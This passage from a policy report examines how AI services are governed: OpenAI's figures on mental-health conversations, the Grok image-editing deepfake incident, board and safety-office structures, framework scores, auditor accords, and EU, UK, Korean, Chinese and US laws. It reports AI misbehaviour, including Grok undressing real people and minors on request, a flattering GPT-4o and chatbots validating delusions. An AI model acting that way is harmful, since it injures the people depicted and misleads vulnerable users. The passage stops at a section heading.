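The rows can't be added together, because one person may show several of the signs. The two suicide figures also measure slightly different things. The share of users covers people who gave an explicit sign of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. City AM's article *ChatGPT* described the 0.15% as people with "routine suicidal thoughts", but one conversation in a week was enough for someone to be counted.

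These figures show how many people depend on ChatGPT's answers being good. They don't measure how much harm it does, since some people in any large population are suicidal and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. In the invented service, the same 0.15% would be 60,000 people a week.

OpenAI also estimated that, after it updated the default model in October, the share of answers that did not fully follow its guidelines fell by about 65% in conversations about mental health, 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not give the shares themselves. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but with more than a million people a week, the first would leave ten times as many answers that fall short.

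The test scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) rose even more, from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance. These tests exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a different model would probably have scored better even without being better overall. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

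Experts also compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, depending on the subject. This is better evidence than automatic grading because the experts could disagree with OpenAI's grading software. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers. OpenAI's automatic tests rated the new model 97% compliant with the company's guidelines on emotional reliance, but if trained clinicians differ on about a quarter of cases, some of them would probably object to answers that passed.

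### Harms that users don't report

Companies can't rely on user feedback to reveal everything their filters miss. Users can be harmed by getting what they wanted, and a company that looks only at ratings would count that harm as a success. A fifteen-year-old who asks for a crash diet and gets one will probably give it a thumbs-up. A man who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts will rate a chatbot highly for agreeing with him, and may mark it down for suggesting a doctor. Someone who slowly loses touch with friends over six months has no single bad answer to complain about.

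Some harms affect people who have never used the service. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 200 websites for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made sexual images of real people, using the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search found that 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men were depicted in such material or associated with it. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were still online. Many of the other cases were pages that linked a woman's name or portrait to an undressing tool, or search results left over from deleted pages.

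Shultz and colleagues criticise EU rules for relying on victims to find and report the images. A parliamentary assistant might do this for her employer, but a schoolgirl usually learns that an image exists when a classmate shows it to her. By then it may have spread for weeks, and a company that counted only complaints would have recorded nothing in that time.

### Grok's edited photographs

An incident is a failure so serious that a company can't wait until the next planned update to fix it. Somebody has to notice it, judge how severe it is, stop it from spreading, repair the cause, tell the people it harmed, and find out why it happened. X and xAI, the companies behind Grok, faced a public test of these steps in the winter of 2025–26.

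In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature for altering images and videos. X users soon found that Grok would undress a real person in a photograph if they posted a request under it. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes millions of sexualised images of adults and minors, mostly women and girls, some of them in violent or humiliating scenes. According to The Decoder, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or revealing images an hour before X restricted the feature. At that rate, Grok would have produced about 160,000 images a day and more than 2 million in two weeks, which is consistent with Dupré's account.

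The estimated number of images of children is lower, but those images are much more serious. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

### Noticing the problem and judging its severity

X could have noticed this without a sophisticated filter. Grok posted many of the images publicly, and counting requests that contained words such as "bikini" or "undress" would have shown a problem within hours. At the rate Oh measured, even a staged release to 1% of users might have produced 1,600 images a day. The actual number would probably have been lower, because people copied requests they saw others make, but a few dozen images would have been enough to reveal the problem.

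Noticing problems also requires staff who have time to look for them. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

The severity of an incident depends on how bad the harm is for each person, how many people it affects, whether it is still growing and whether anyone can undo it. Grok's images scored badly on all four. When images show children, one confirmed case is enough to justify switching a feature off. X had earlier called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item" in one of the annual risk reports it files under EU law, and considered its controls sufficient, according to Vergnolle. Dupré writes that Elon Musk, who owned X and the company behind Grok, at first laughed at the images of undressed people, and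 that he praised the growth in X's user numbers.

### Two weeks of restrictions

X responded in stages, and each stage left a way around it.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | A warning that users who prompt Grok for illegal content will face penalties | Everything, for anyone willing to take the risk |
| 9 January | Image generation and editing only for paying subscribers | Everything, for subscribers |
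| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing through the Grok account on X, even for subscribers | Edits in other apps, according to press reports |
| 14 January | No images of people in bikinis or underwear in countries where making them is illegal | Such images in other countries |

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports X's early warning to users that prompting Grok for illegal content would have the same consequences as uploading it. The warning treated users as the problem, which was partly right, since Grok undressed people in images only when users asked it to. But a threat deters only people who expect to be caught, and at thousands of images an hour, most of these users could expect not to be.

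Limiting the feature to subscribers reduced the number of people who could use it but did not make any request safer. Fortune (2026) noted that X could, in theory, identify subscribers more easily because it had their card details, but that experts, regulators and victims did not consider the change a solution. It looked to some of them as if X was charging for the harm.

The block of 14 January was the first to deal with the images themselves. X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing (The Express Tribune, 2026). According to The Decoder, accounts seeking sexual content involving minors would be reported to the police.

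At least two weeks had passed since the feature's launch. In July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler, xAI switched the bot off after 16 hours. It could also have switched off image editing on the first day. People who wanted to brighten a holiday photo would have had to wait, but each day the feature stayed on added another 160,000 images at the rate Oh measured.

### Did the block work?

The block covered one route to the model. Two days later, Tsimitakis (2026) wrote in *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* that, according to reports, the editing feature was still available in other applications. Blocking only one route is a typical mistake in a service that has several. Users may reach the same model through a reply on X, a tab inside the app, a separate app and a website, each with its own filters. A fix needs to be tested through every route, from free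 and paid accounts and from several countries. Four routes, two kinds of account and three countries already make 24 combinations, and a tester would need to try each with many differently worded requests.

Testers can use photographs of adult colleagues who have consented. They usually can't test the worst case, because creating a sexual image of a child is a crime in most countries, even to check a filter. They can check whether Grok refuses the milder requests that lead up to such an image, and whether a separate filter detects a child's face before any editing begins.

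According to Digital Policy Alert, the UK online safety regulator Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X for February and March 2026, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. This is about the best test an outsider could run, because X can't choose the questions. Ofcom's October case update does not give the results.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-made content still on the Grok platform. This could mean that people were still making new images or that nobody had removed the old ones. Both would be failures, but they need different fixes. A filter on new requests does not remove existing images, which X would have had to find and delete.

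### Telling the people in the pictures

Most plans for notifying victims are designed for victims who are customers, as when a bank writes to people whose data it has lost, but in the Grok case the customer was the person who asked for the image. When someone asks Grok to edit a photograph that another user has posted, X knows which account posted it and could send that account a message with a copy of the request, a removal button and advice on going to the police. Some recipients would be distressed to learn about an image that few people had seen, so the message should not include the picture.

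This wouldn't reach everybody. Dupré describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee in which abusers had used school yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of them. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports on plaintiffs who say Grok made naked images from pictures taken of them as children. X could not have known whom to write to in such cases. It could offer a form where anyone, with or without an account, can submit a photograph and have the company look for altered copies. When the company finds an altered image, it can use that image's digital fingerprint to remove other copies and share the fingerprint with other platforms.

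Speed matters more than thoroughness at this point. Shultz and colleagues note that new rules in the US and the UK require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline.

### Finding out why it happened

A useful review establishes who approved the feature, what they tested, and what change would have led someone to stop it. OpenAI answered most of these questions within about a week of withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o. In this case, regulators, courts and researchers have taken over much of the review.

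According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, Ofcom contacted X in early January, found X's first answer unsatisfactory and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions but said it still wanted to know "what went wrong and what's being done to fix it". Ofcom had not reached a finding when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed an unrelated fault that let some accounts see pornography without an age check. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

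Ofcom also decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. It can therefore examine what Grok did on X, but not the company that built the model. This makes it harder for the regulator to find out why the image editor launched without the block that was added two weeks later.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle's research suggests that X did not properly assess them, since none of the three annual risk reports it has filed under the EU's rules mentions Grok. X might argue that Grok is a separate product, but Vergnolle concludes that it is either part of X's service or closely enough related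 that X should have assessed it. That seems right, because Grok works by replying to posts on X, and a risk assessment is of little use if a company can leave out its newest and riskiest feature by calling it a separate product.

Canada's privacy regulator acted faster, finding in June that Grok had broken privacy law by enabling deepfakes of people who had not consented (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users and misled the public about its safety. Vergnolle similarly writes that the guardrails were "removed, or never built". No court has yet ruled on the states' claim, and the internal messages that would settle it may become public only at trial.

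The companies still put much of the blame on users. According to Sostav's *xAI подала в суд на пользователя за создание запрещенных дипфейков* (2026), xAI sued a user in July over banned deepfakes, demanding compensation and a lifetime ban. X answered the two states with a long statement about protecting children, in a tone that Dupré found much more serious than Musk's in January. Users who make such images certainly deserve blame, but xAI's product made them on request while its rules banned them, and xAI could have added its 14 January block in December.

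## Who decides inside the company and who checks from outside

xAI could have added that block in December only if somebody who saw the images had the authority to change the feature, or could quickly reach somebody who did. Companies usually divide this authority among three layers. The teams that run a service make most of the decisions, a separate safety or risk office advises and checks them, and the board of directors supervises both and settles the most serious cases.

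### NAVER's three layers

NAVER's service teams carry out AI Safety Framework 2.0 under the guidance of the AI Safety Center, which the company set up in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer. The board, through its risk management committee, is the "final decision-making body" on AI safety.

The three layers differ in what they can stop, what they find out and what they lose from a delay. The table describes a typical large operator.

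| | Service team | Safety office | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | Its own launches and settings, within minutes | Only what the company lets it block | Anything, but only once somebody brings it to the board |
| What it finds out | Nearly everything about its own feature | What teams submit, plus complaints and test results | Summaries that executives choose |
| What a delay costs it | Missed targets | Very little | Slower growth and unhappy shareholders |

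A second layer is needed because the team that wants to add memory to a chatbot, though it knows the feature best, also has the most to lose by waiting. NAVER promises that its centre "maintains its independence" while supporting and training the teams. A separate chain of command should help, because the head of shopping presumably can't cut the budget of the people who question the shopping agent. But NAVER describes the centre's work as guidance. It doesn't say whether the centre can block a launch, or whether its staff can take a disagreement to the board if the responsible executive sides with the product team.

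The safety office's ability to report directly to the board matters because information gets lost on the way up. Suppose the office selects which staff concerns to pass to an executive, who then selects which of those to put before the board. If the office and the executive each recognise and pass on four out of five of the serious concerns they receive, the board hears about 64% of them. If the office reported directly to the board, the board would hear about 80%.

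A board is also far too slow to handle incidents. Grok praised Hitler for 16 hours before xAI switched it off, and few boards could have met within that time. Someone on duty needs permission to switch off a feature at any hour without asking anyone, and needs to know that they won't be fired for a false alarm. NAVER's framework has no such role, though the company may have one in its operating procedures.

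Banks commonly use a different third layer, internal auditors who report to the board and check whether the first two layers do what they promised. NAVER mentions no internal auditors in its framework, so its board would have to rely on the accounts of the people it supervises.

### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported that internal documents showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. For years, human reviewers had assessed new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook before release. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People review a project if it involves a new kind of risk or if the team asks them to.

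Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human experts for new and complex ones, but the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. A former Meta executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would increase risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said that the company doesn't judge product managers and engineers mainly on privacy, and that earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking.

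In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 according to press reports, and told staff that automated controls had reduced the need for manual work. This strengthens the critics' case, because the benefit of automation depends on how a company uses the time it saves.

Suppose an operator makes 10,000 changes a year, of which 200 are seriously risky, and its reviewers have an hour for each change. They catch 70% of the risky changes and miss 60. The operator then installs an automated system that sends 1,000 changes to the reviewers, including 180 of the risky ones. If it keeps all its reviewers, they have ten hours for each change and might catch 95% of the risky ones they see. They would miss nine, and with the 20 that never reached them the total would be 29, about half as many as before. If the operator instead dismisses nine in ten reviewers, those who remain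 have an hour for each change and again catch 70% of the risky ones they see. They miss 54, and the total rises to 74.

The numbers are invented, and Meta's system may sort changes better or worse than this hypothetical one. Meta could settle much of the argument by having experts review a random sample of the launches the system approved on its own and publishing how many serious risks they found.

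Human review can fail too. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages allowing these conversations only after Reuters asked about them.

### When safety costs users

Many safety measures make a service less engaging, at least for some people. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A product team can pursue both growth and safety, but a change that leads a lonely man to open the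 app every night instead of twice a week will look like a success in the growth metrics.

The most direct way for companies to handle this conflict is a veto. Stelling and colleagues describe how two AI developers make decisions about their most advanced models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, but the board can reverse their decision. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions. The researchers weren't sure whether that officer is there to make decisions or to challenge them, which matters because nobody can independently check a decision they helped to make.

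Safety staff may hesitate to use a veto, because blocking a popular feature makes enemies and nobody can see the harm they prevented. A company can more easily ask a manager who overrules testers to write down the testers' concern, the reasons for going ahead, and what result would show that the testers were right. OpenAI put favourable user ratings above its testers' unease about GPT-4o. Under this rule, a manager would have had to name the test that showed the model's tone was harmless. No such test existed, and having to write that down might have delayed the launch.

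Pay can also give executives a reason to accept delay. After serious breaches at Microsoft, its president, Brad Smith, told the US Congress in June 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual performance part of senior leaders' bonuses. A company running an AI service could do the same for safety, but choosing the measure is difficult. If executives earn more when fewer incidents are reported, staff will report fewer even if harm to users hasn't fallen. A safer measure would be the prevalence of harm in a random sample of conversations, provided that someone outside the executive's department draws and labels the sample.

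Protected reporting helps when the other checks fail. Anthropic promises staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy and protection from retaliation. Reports about the responsible officer can go to the board, and the company says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Stelling and colleagues scored these commitments at 90% and gave the same score to G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. In a consumer service, a contractor who reads flagged chats may be the first to notice a pattern, so these protections should cover contractors as well as employees.

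### How the frameworks scored

Those percentages come from the most detailed published grading of company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows their scores for NAVER and six US developers.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
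|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| NAVER (2024 version) | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. The governance gap should be the easiest to close, since other industries have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only G42 had a proper management committee for risk.

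NAVER's overall score was low, but two of its marks were among the best in the study. It got 90% for giving its board the final say, the same as OpenAI, and 90% for evaluating frontier systems on a fixed schedule. The new framework keeps the board's role but leaves out the schedule.

Most of the companies did badly on risks that appear only after release, which consumer services face constantly. Nine scored 10% or less on finding new kinds of risk in live use, and ten did on feeding such discoveries back into their assessments. Meta scored highest on feeding discoveries back, with 75%, because it commits to designing new tests when experts identify new threats. But its process starts only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, so evidence that a model can carry out part of one might change nothing. NAVER's new promise to add newly found risks to its taxonomy would probably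 score higher here than its 2024 text did.

The scores measure what companies promise in public, and their practice can be better or worse. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual safety document. The graders checked whether a process existed but didn't judge its quality. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Other graders rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

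The greater limitation for a consumer service is that the criteria concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. A company could handle eating disorders, fraud and false summaries very well and still score close to zero.

### Six auditors by the end of December

Only someone with access to a company can check whether it keeps its promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for frontier models. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. This structure resembles NAVER's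 but adds an outside auditor.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold the board committee's review by the same date.

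On paper, this is an advance for most of the six companies. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% each for external audit. Anthropic got 75%, but its yearly outside review covered only whether the company followed its own procedures. Assessing whether the controls work would be much harder and more useful.

The accord also has clear weaknesses. The companies choose the auditors, presumably pay them, and can leave without a legal penalty. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish, and the new deadlines don't include one for publishing their findings. None of the twelve companies that SaferAI graded had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes "police yourselves" in a one-line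 summary of the terms.

The audits may also miss most of what goes wrong in a consumer service. The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports a similar emphasis in the December statement, which asks for controls on models that access systems "in unexpected ways". A company could pass an audit of all these controls while its image editor turns photos of schoolgirls into fake nudes on request, because the editor would be doing what its users expected.

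### NAVER and Kakao look outside

Kakao's safety reviews have relied heavily on its own tests. In August 2026 the company announced that two of its small language models had come first in a safety comparison with models of similar size, including ones from Google and Alibaba. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*, Kakao ran the comparison on a platform it had built. Kakao therefore made the models, designed the test and produced the ranking, and people who know both a model and its test can easily favour the model without meaning to. The result may well be right all the same, since a platform made for Korean should find faults that foreign tests miss.

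In October, 유 reported that NAVER and Kakao were combining their own evaluations with external verification. NAVER says in its framework that it seeks advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions, but it doesn't name them or promise to publish their advice. It also works with South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, an industry standards body.

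Advice is weaker than an audit because the company chooses which questions to ask. An expert whom NAVER consults about AI Tab's answers on medicines might never see the shopping agent's payment step. An outside auditor would start from a list of everything the company runs and choose what to examine. 유 reports that NAVER already sorts the risks of its AI services into 110 detailed items, compared with nine cells in the public framework. The auditor could pick ten of those items and five services, then ask for the test results for each combination. If NAVER published the list, users could also see whether it includes emotional dependence or leaked chats, which have no clear place among the nine cells.

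### Checks on models and checks on services

Most of the capacity for outside checks is going into testing models. The Korean institute has evaluated major Korean and foreign models since November 2024, and ZDNet Korea reported in June 2026 that the institute would gradually start publishing the results. According to ZDNet Korea, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body for testing frontier models and responding to accidents, which could start work around the turn of the year. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also argues that model developers can't be solely responsible for safety, since platforms and app makers see different risks and control different safeguards. For platforms and app makers, though, it mainly proposes customer checks, limits on what agents may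 do, and records that outsiders can verify.

One reason to begin with models is that a single test of a model informs every service that uses it. Another is that a dangerous model can do the most damage. A model version also stays the same long enough to study, while a chatbot's prompt may change between the test and the report.

Outside checks on services are scattered. Some come from regulators after something has gone wrong, as with Snap's My AI and Grok's image editor, and others come from advocacy groups. Common Sense Media, which publishes risk ratings of AI products, rated Google's Gemini for teenagers "high risk" in September 2025 because it seemed to be the adult version with some safety features added. Such groups can act before regulators do, but they also need money, and Common Sense Media has partnered with OpenAI, a competitor of Google, since 2024.

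A private market for AI safety testing is also developing. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ “대출 된다”는 AI 오답 잡는다…셀렉트스타의 'AI 안전검사' 현장*, visits Selectstar, a Korean company that attacks and tests the AI services businesses use. It checks, for example, whether an AI wrongly tells a customer that a loan is available. A general test of the model would probably miss this mistake, because the right answer depends on the lender's own rules. But the lender is Selectstar's client, so it can usually decide what the testers examine and whether anyone else learns the result.

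A stronger check would combine outside tests with access to the company's records. Outside testers could hold adult and teenage accounts that the operator can't identify as test accounts, and ask the same undisclosed questions every week. This would quickly show if the teenage version was recommending crash diets. It would be little help in finding rare failures, because a few thousand conversations a week are as likely to miss them as a few thousand tests before launch.

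To find those, the auditor has to draw a large sample from the operator's logs, which contain things people told a chatbot because they thought nobody else would read them. The auditor could work on the company's premises, using logs with names removed, and be barred from taking copies. Some users would still object, with good reason, because a conversation about a marriage or an illness can identify someone without a name. But the operator's own reviewers already read some of these conversations, and users now have to rely on the operator's account of how well they do it.

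## Laws that apply because of a service's size or a change to it

An outside auditor can read a company's logs only if the company agrees or a law requires it. Laws on advanced models often apply once a developer has used a certain amount of computing in training, but the amount used stays the same whatever an operator later builds around the model. For services, the number of users and significant changes are better triggers. The number of users limits how many people a failure can reach directly. Changes matter because a chatbot that was safe in March may not be safe after an update in June.

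### The EU's threshold of 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the European Commission has designated such a service, the company must assess the service's "systemic risks" at least once a year. Article 34 also requires an assessment before the company launches functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The company must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

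On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections and users' mental well-being. There are 28 designated services in total, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

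Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the DSA defines a search engine as a service for searching, in principle, all websites, and that ChatGPT met this definition once it could search the web. They write that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU.

If the duties cover only web search, OpenAI would have to assess what ChatGPT finds online about medicines but could ignore its conversations with a man who talks to it for six hours a day and never asks it to search. The Commission's announcement suggests a broader reading, because it names ChatGPT as a whole and lists mental well-being among the risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission has supervised the service for some months.

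### Significant changes in the UK

Under the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, companies running small or large services must carry out a new risk assessment before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". One assessment covers illegal content, and another covers harm to children if they are likely to use the service. "Any aspect" is broad enough to include a system prompt, a default setting or a filter. After the change, the company must also promptly review whether it still complies, according to Ofcom's *Record Keeping and Review Guidance*.

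Ofcom warns in its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* that removing an existing safety measure may count as a significant change. A company might therefore need to do a risk assessment before switching off a filter for diet plans because it kept blocking recipes. Even a company that changes nothing has to review its assessment at least once a year.

A search service with more than 7 million monthly UK users can fall into a special category. Services in that category must send Ofcom their assessment of illegal content and publish a summary of its findings.

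The *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to services where users share content and to search services, as Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for the UK Parliament. The Act defines search services to include any internet service that contains a search engine. A chatbot may therefore be in scope if it searches the web or lets users share its answers. A standalone chatbot that does neither is out of scope, as the government acknowledges in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

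The result is hard to defend, because a recipe assistant that searches the web can fall under the Act while a companion app for lonely people stays outside it. An operator could also escape some duties by removing a search tool and a share button. Because of the same gap, Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the way it investigated Grok on X. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a power to close the gap. They opened a consultation on 8 December that runs until 26 January 2027, and plan to put regulations before Parliament that year.

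### South Korea's grace period

The duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, depend mainly on the kind of AI a company offers and what it is for. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, such as telling users that a service uses it, and safety requirements for frontier models. It also describes wider duties for high-impact AI in sensitive areas, such as loan screening, where a company must manage risks and provide human oversight.

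The law's "operators" include both companies that develop AI and companies that build it into products, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A platform that uses a supplier's model therefore can't pass every duty to that supplier. NAVER is both kinds of operator because it develops models and runs services on them.

The number of users matters mainly for foreign companies. A foreign company without an office in South Korea must name a local representative if it has at least a million daily users there or its revenue passes certain limits. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the science ministry expected the rule to apply to both companies. A representative gives the regulator a local contact but does not make the service safer.

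The penalties are small. A company that fails to give the required notices faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The ministry is generally postponing both fines and investigations for at least the first year. The US International Trade Administration lists exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

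Critics call this a law in name only. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry argues that companies need time to learn what the law requires, and it has opened a help desk and published five sets of guidelines. That need is a fair reason to delay fines for a missing label, but a weaker reason to delay investigations, which would show companies and the ministry where the rules are unclear. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* found that the definition of high-impact AI was still unclear in the first draft of the decree, in September 2025.

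### China's rules for AI companions

One article of China's Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services covers both triggers, a service's size and a change to it. Five government bodies issued the Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

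Article 22 of the final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated into Japanese, requires a provider to assess its service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator in several situations. These include launching a service or adding a related function, using new technology that significantly changes the service, and having a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

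China's monthly threshold is 1/450 of the EU's, although China has about three times as many people. The low threshold makes sense for AI companions, which can severely harm a small number of people. It also makes an operator much less likely to grow for years before anyone checks it.

The assessment has to cover how the provider recognises and helps users in extreme distress, how it handles complaints, how long people use the service, and how old they are. Providers must also put safety measures into operation at the same time as the functions they protect. xAI would have broken a rule like this when it launched Grok's image editor without the block it added weeks later.

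Fines under China's rules for AI companion services are also low. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the maximum as 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for a violation that endangers life or health and causes harm. The more serious threats are an order to stop the service and removal from app stores. App stores must check a provider's assessment before listing its app.

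### California and the newer state laws

The United States has no federal law like this, but several states regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to say that a user is talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. New York's law requires crisis referrals and reminders that the user is talking to a computer.

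Neither California's law nor New York's has a minimum number of users or requires a new assessment when the service changes. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that enforcement in both states comes after a violation. In California, an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

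Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027. They focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and restrict some manipulative techniques when the user is a minor, such as reward loops and messages in which a chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. According to Just Security, US adults have no protection equivalent to China's general rule against encouraging dependence.

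The table compares the main triggers, duties and penalties.

| Law | Size trigger | Change trigger | Main duty | Highest fine or damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | A function likely to have a critical impact | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with a yearly audit | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK, Online Safety Act | None for the basic duty | Any significant change | Assess illegal content and harm to children | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
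| South Korea, AI Basic Act | A million daily users, for foreign companies | None, though a new use can make AI high-impact | Inform users; manage risks if the AI is high-impact | 30 million won |
| China, Interim Measures | A million registered or 100,000 monthly users | A related new function, or a major change through new technology | Assess safety and file a report | 200,000 yuan |
| California, SB 243 | None | None, though a change can make a service a companion | Disclose AI, prevent suicide content, remind minors | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
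| New York, companion law | None | As in California | Disclose AI and refer users in crisis | $15,000 a day |

A company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue could be fined up to $1 billion in the UK and $600 million in the EU, but only about $20,000 in South Korea. A company that prioritized its legal duties by the size of the fine would therefore give the Korean law little attention.

### One memory update under each law

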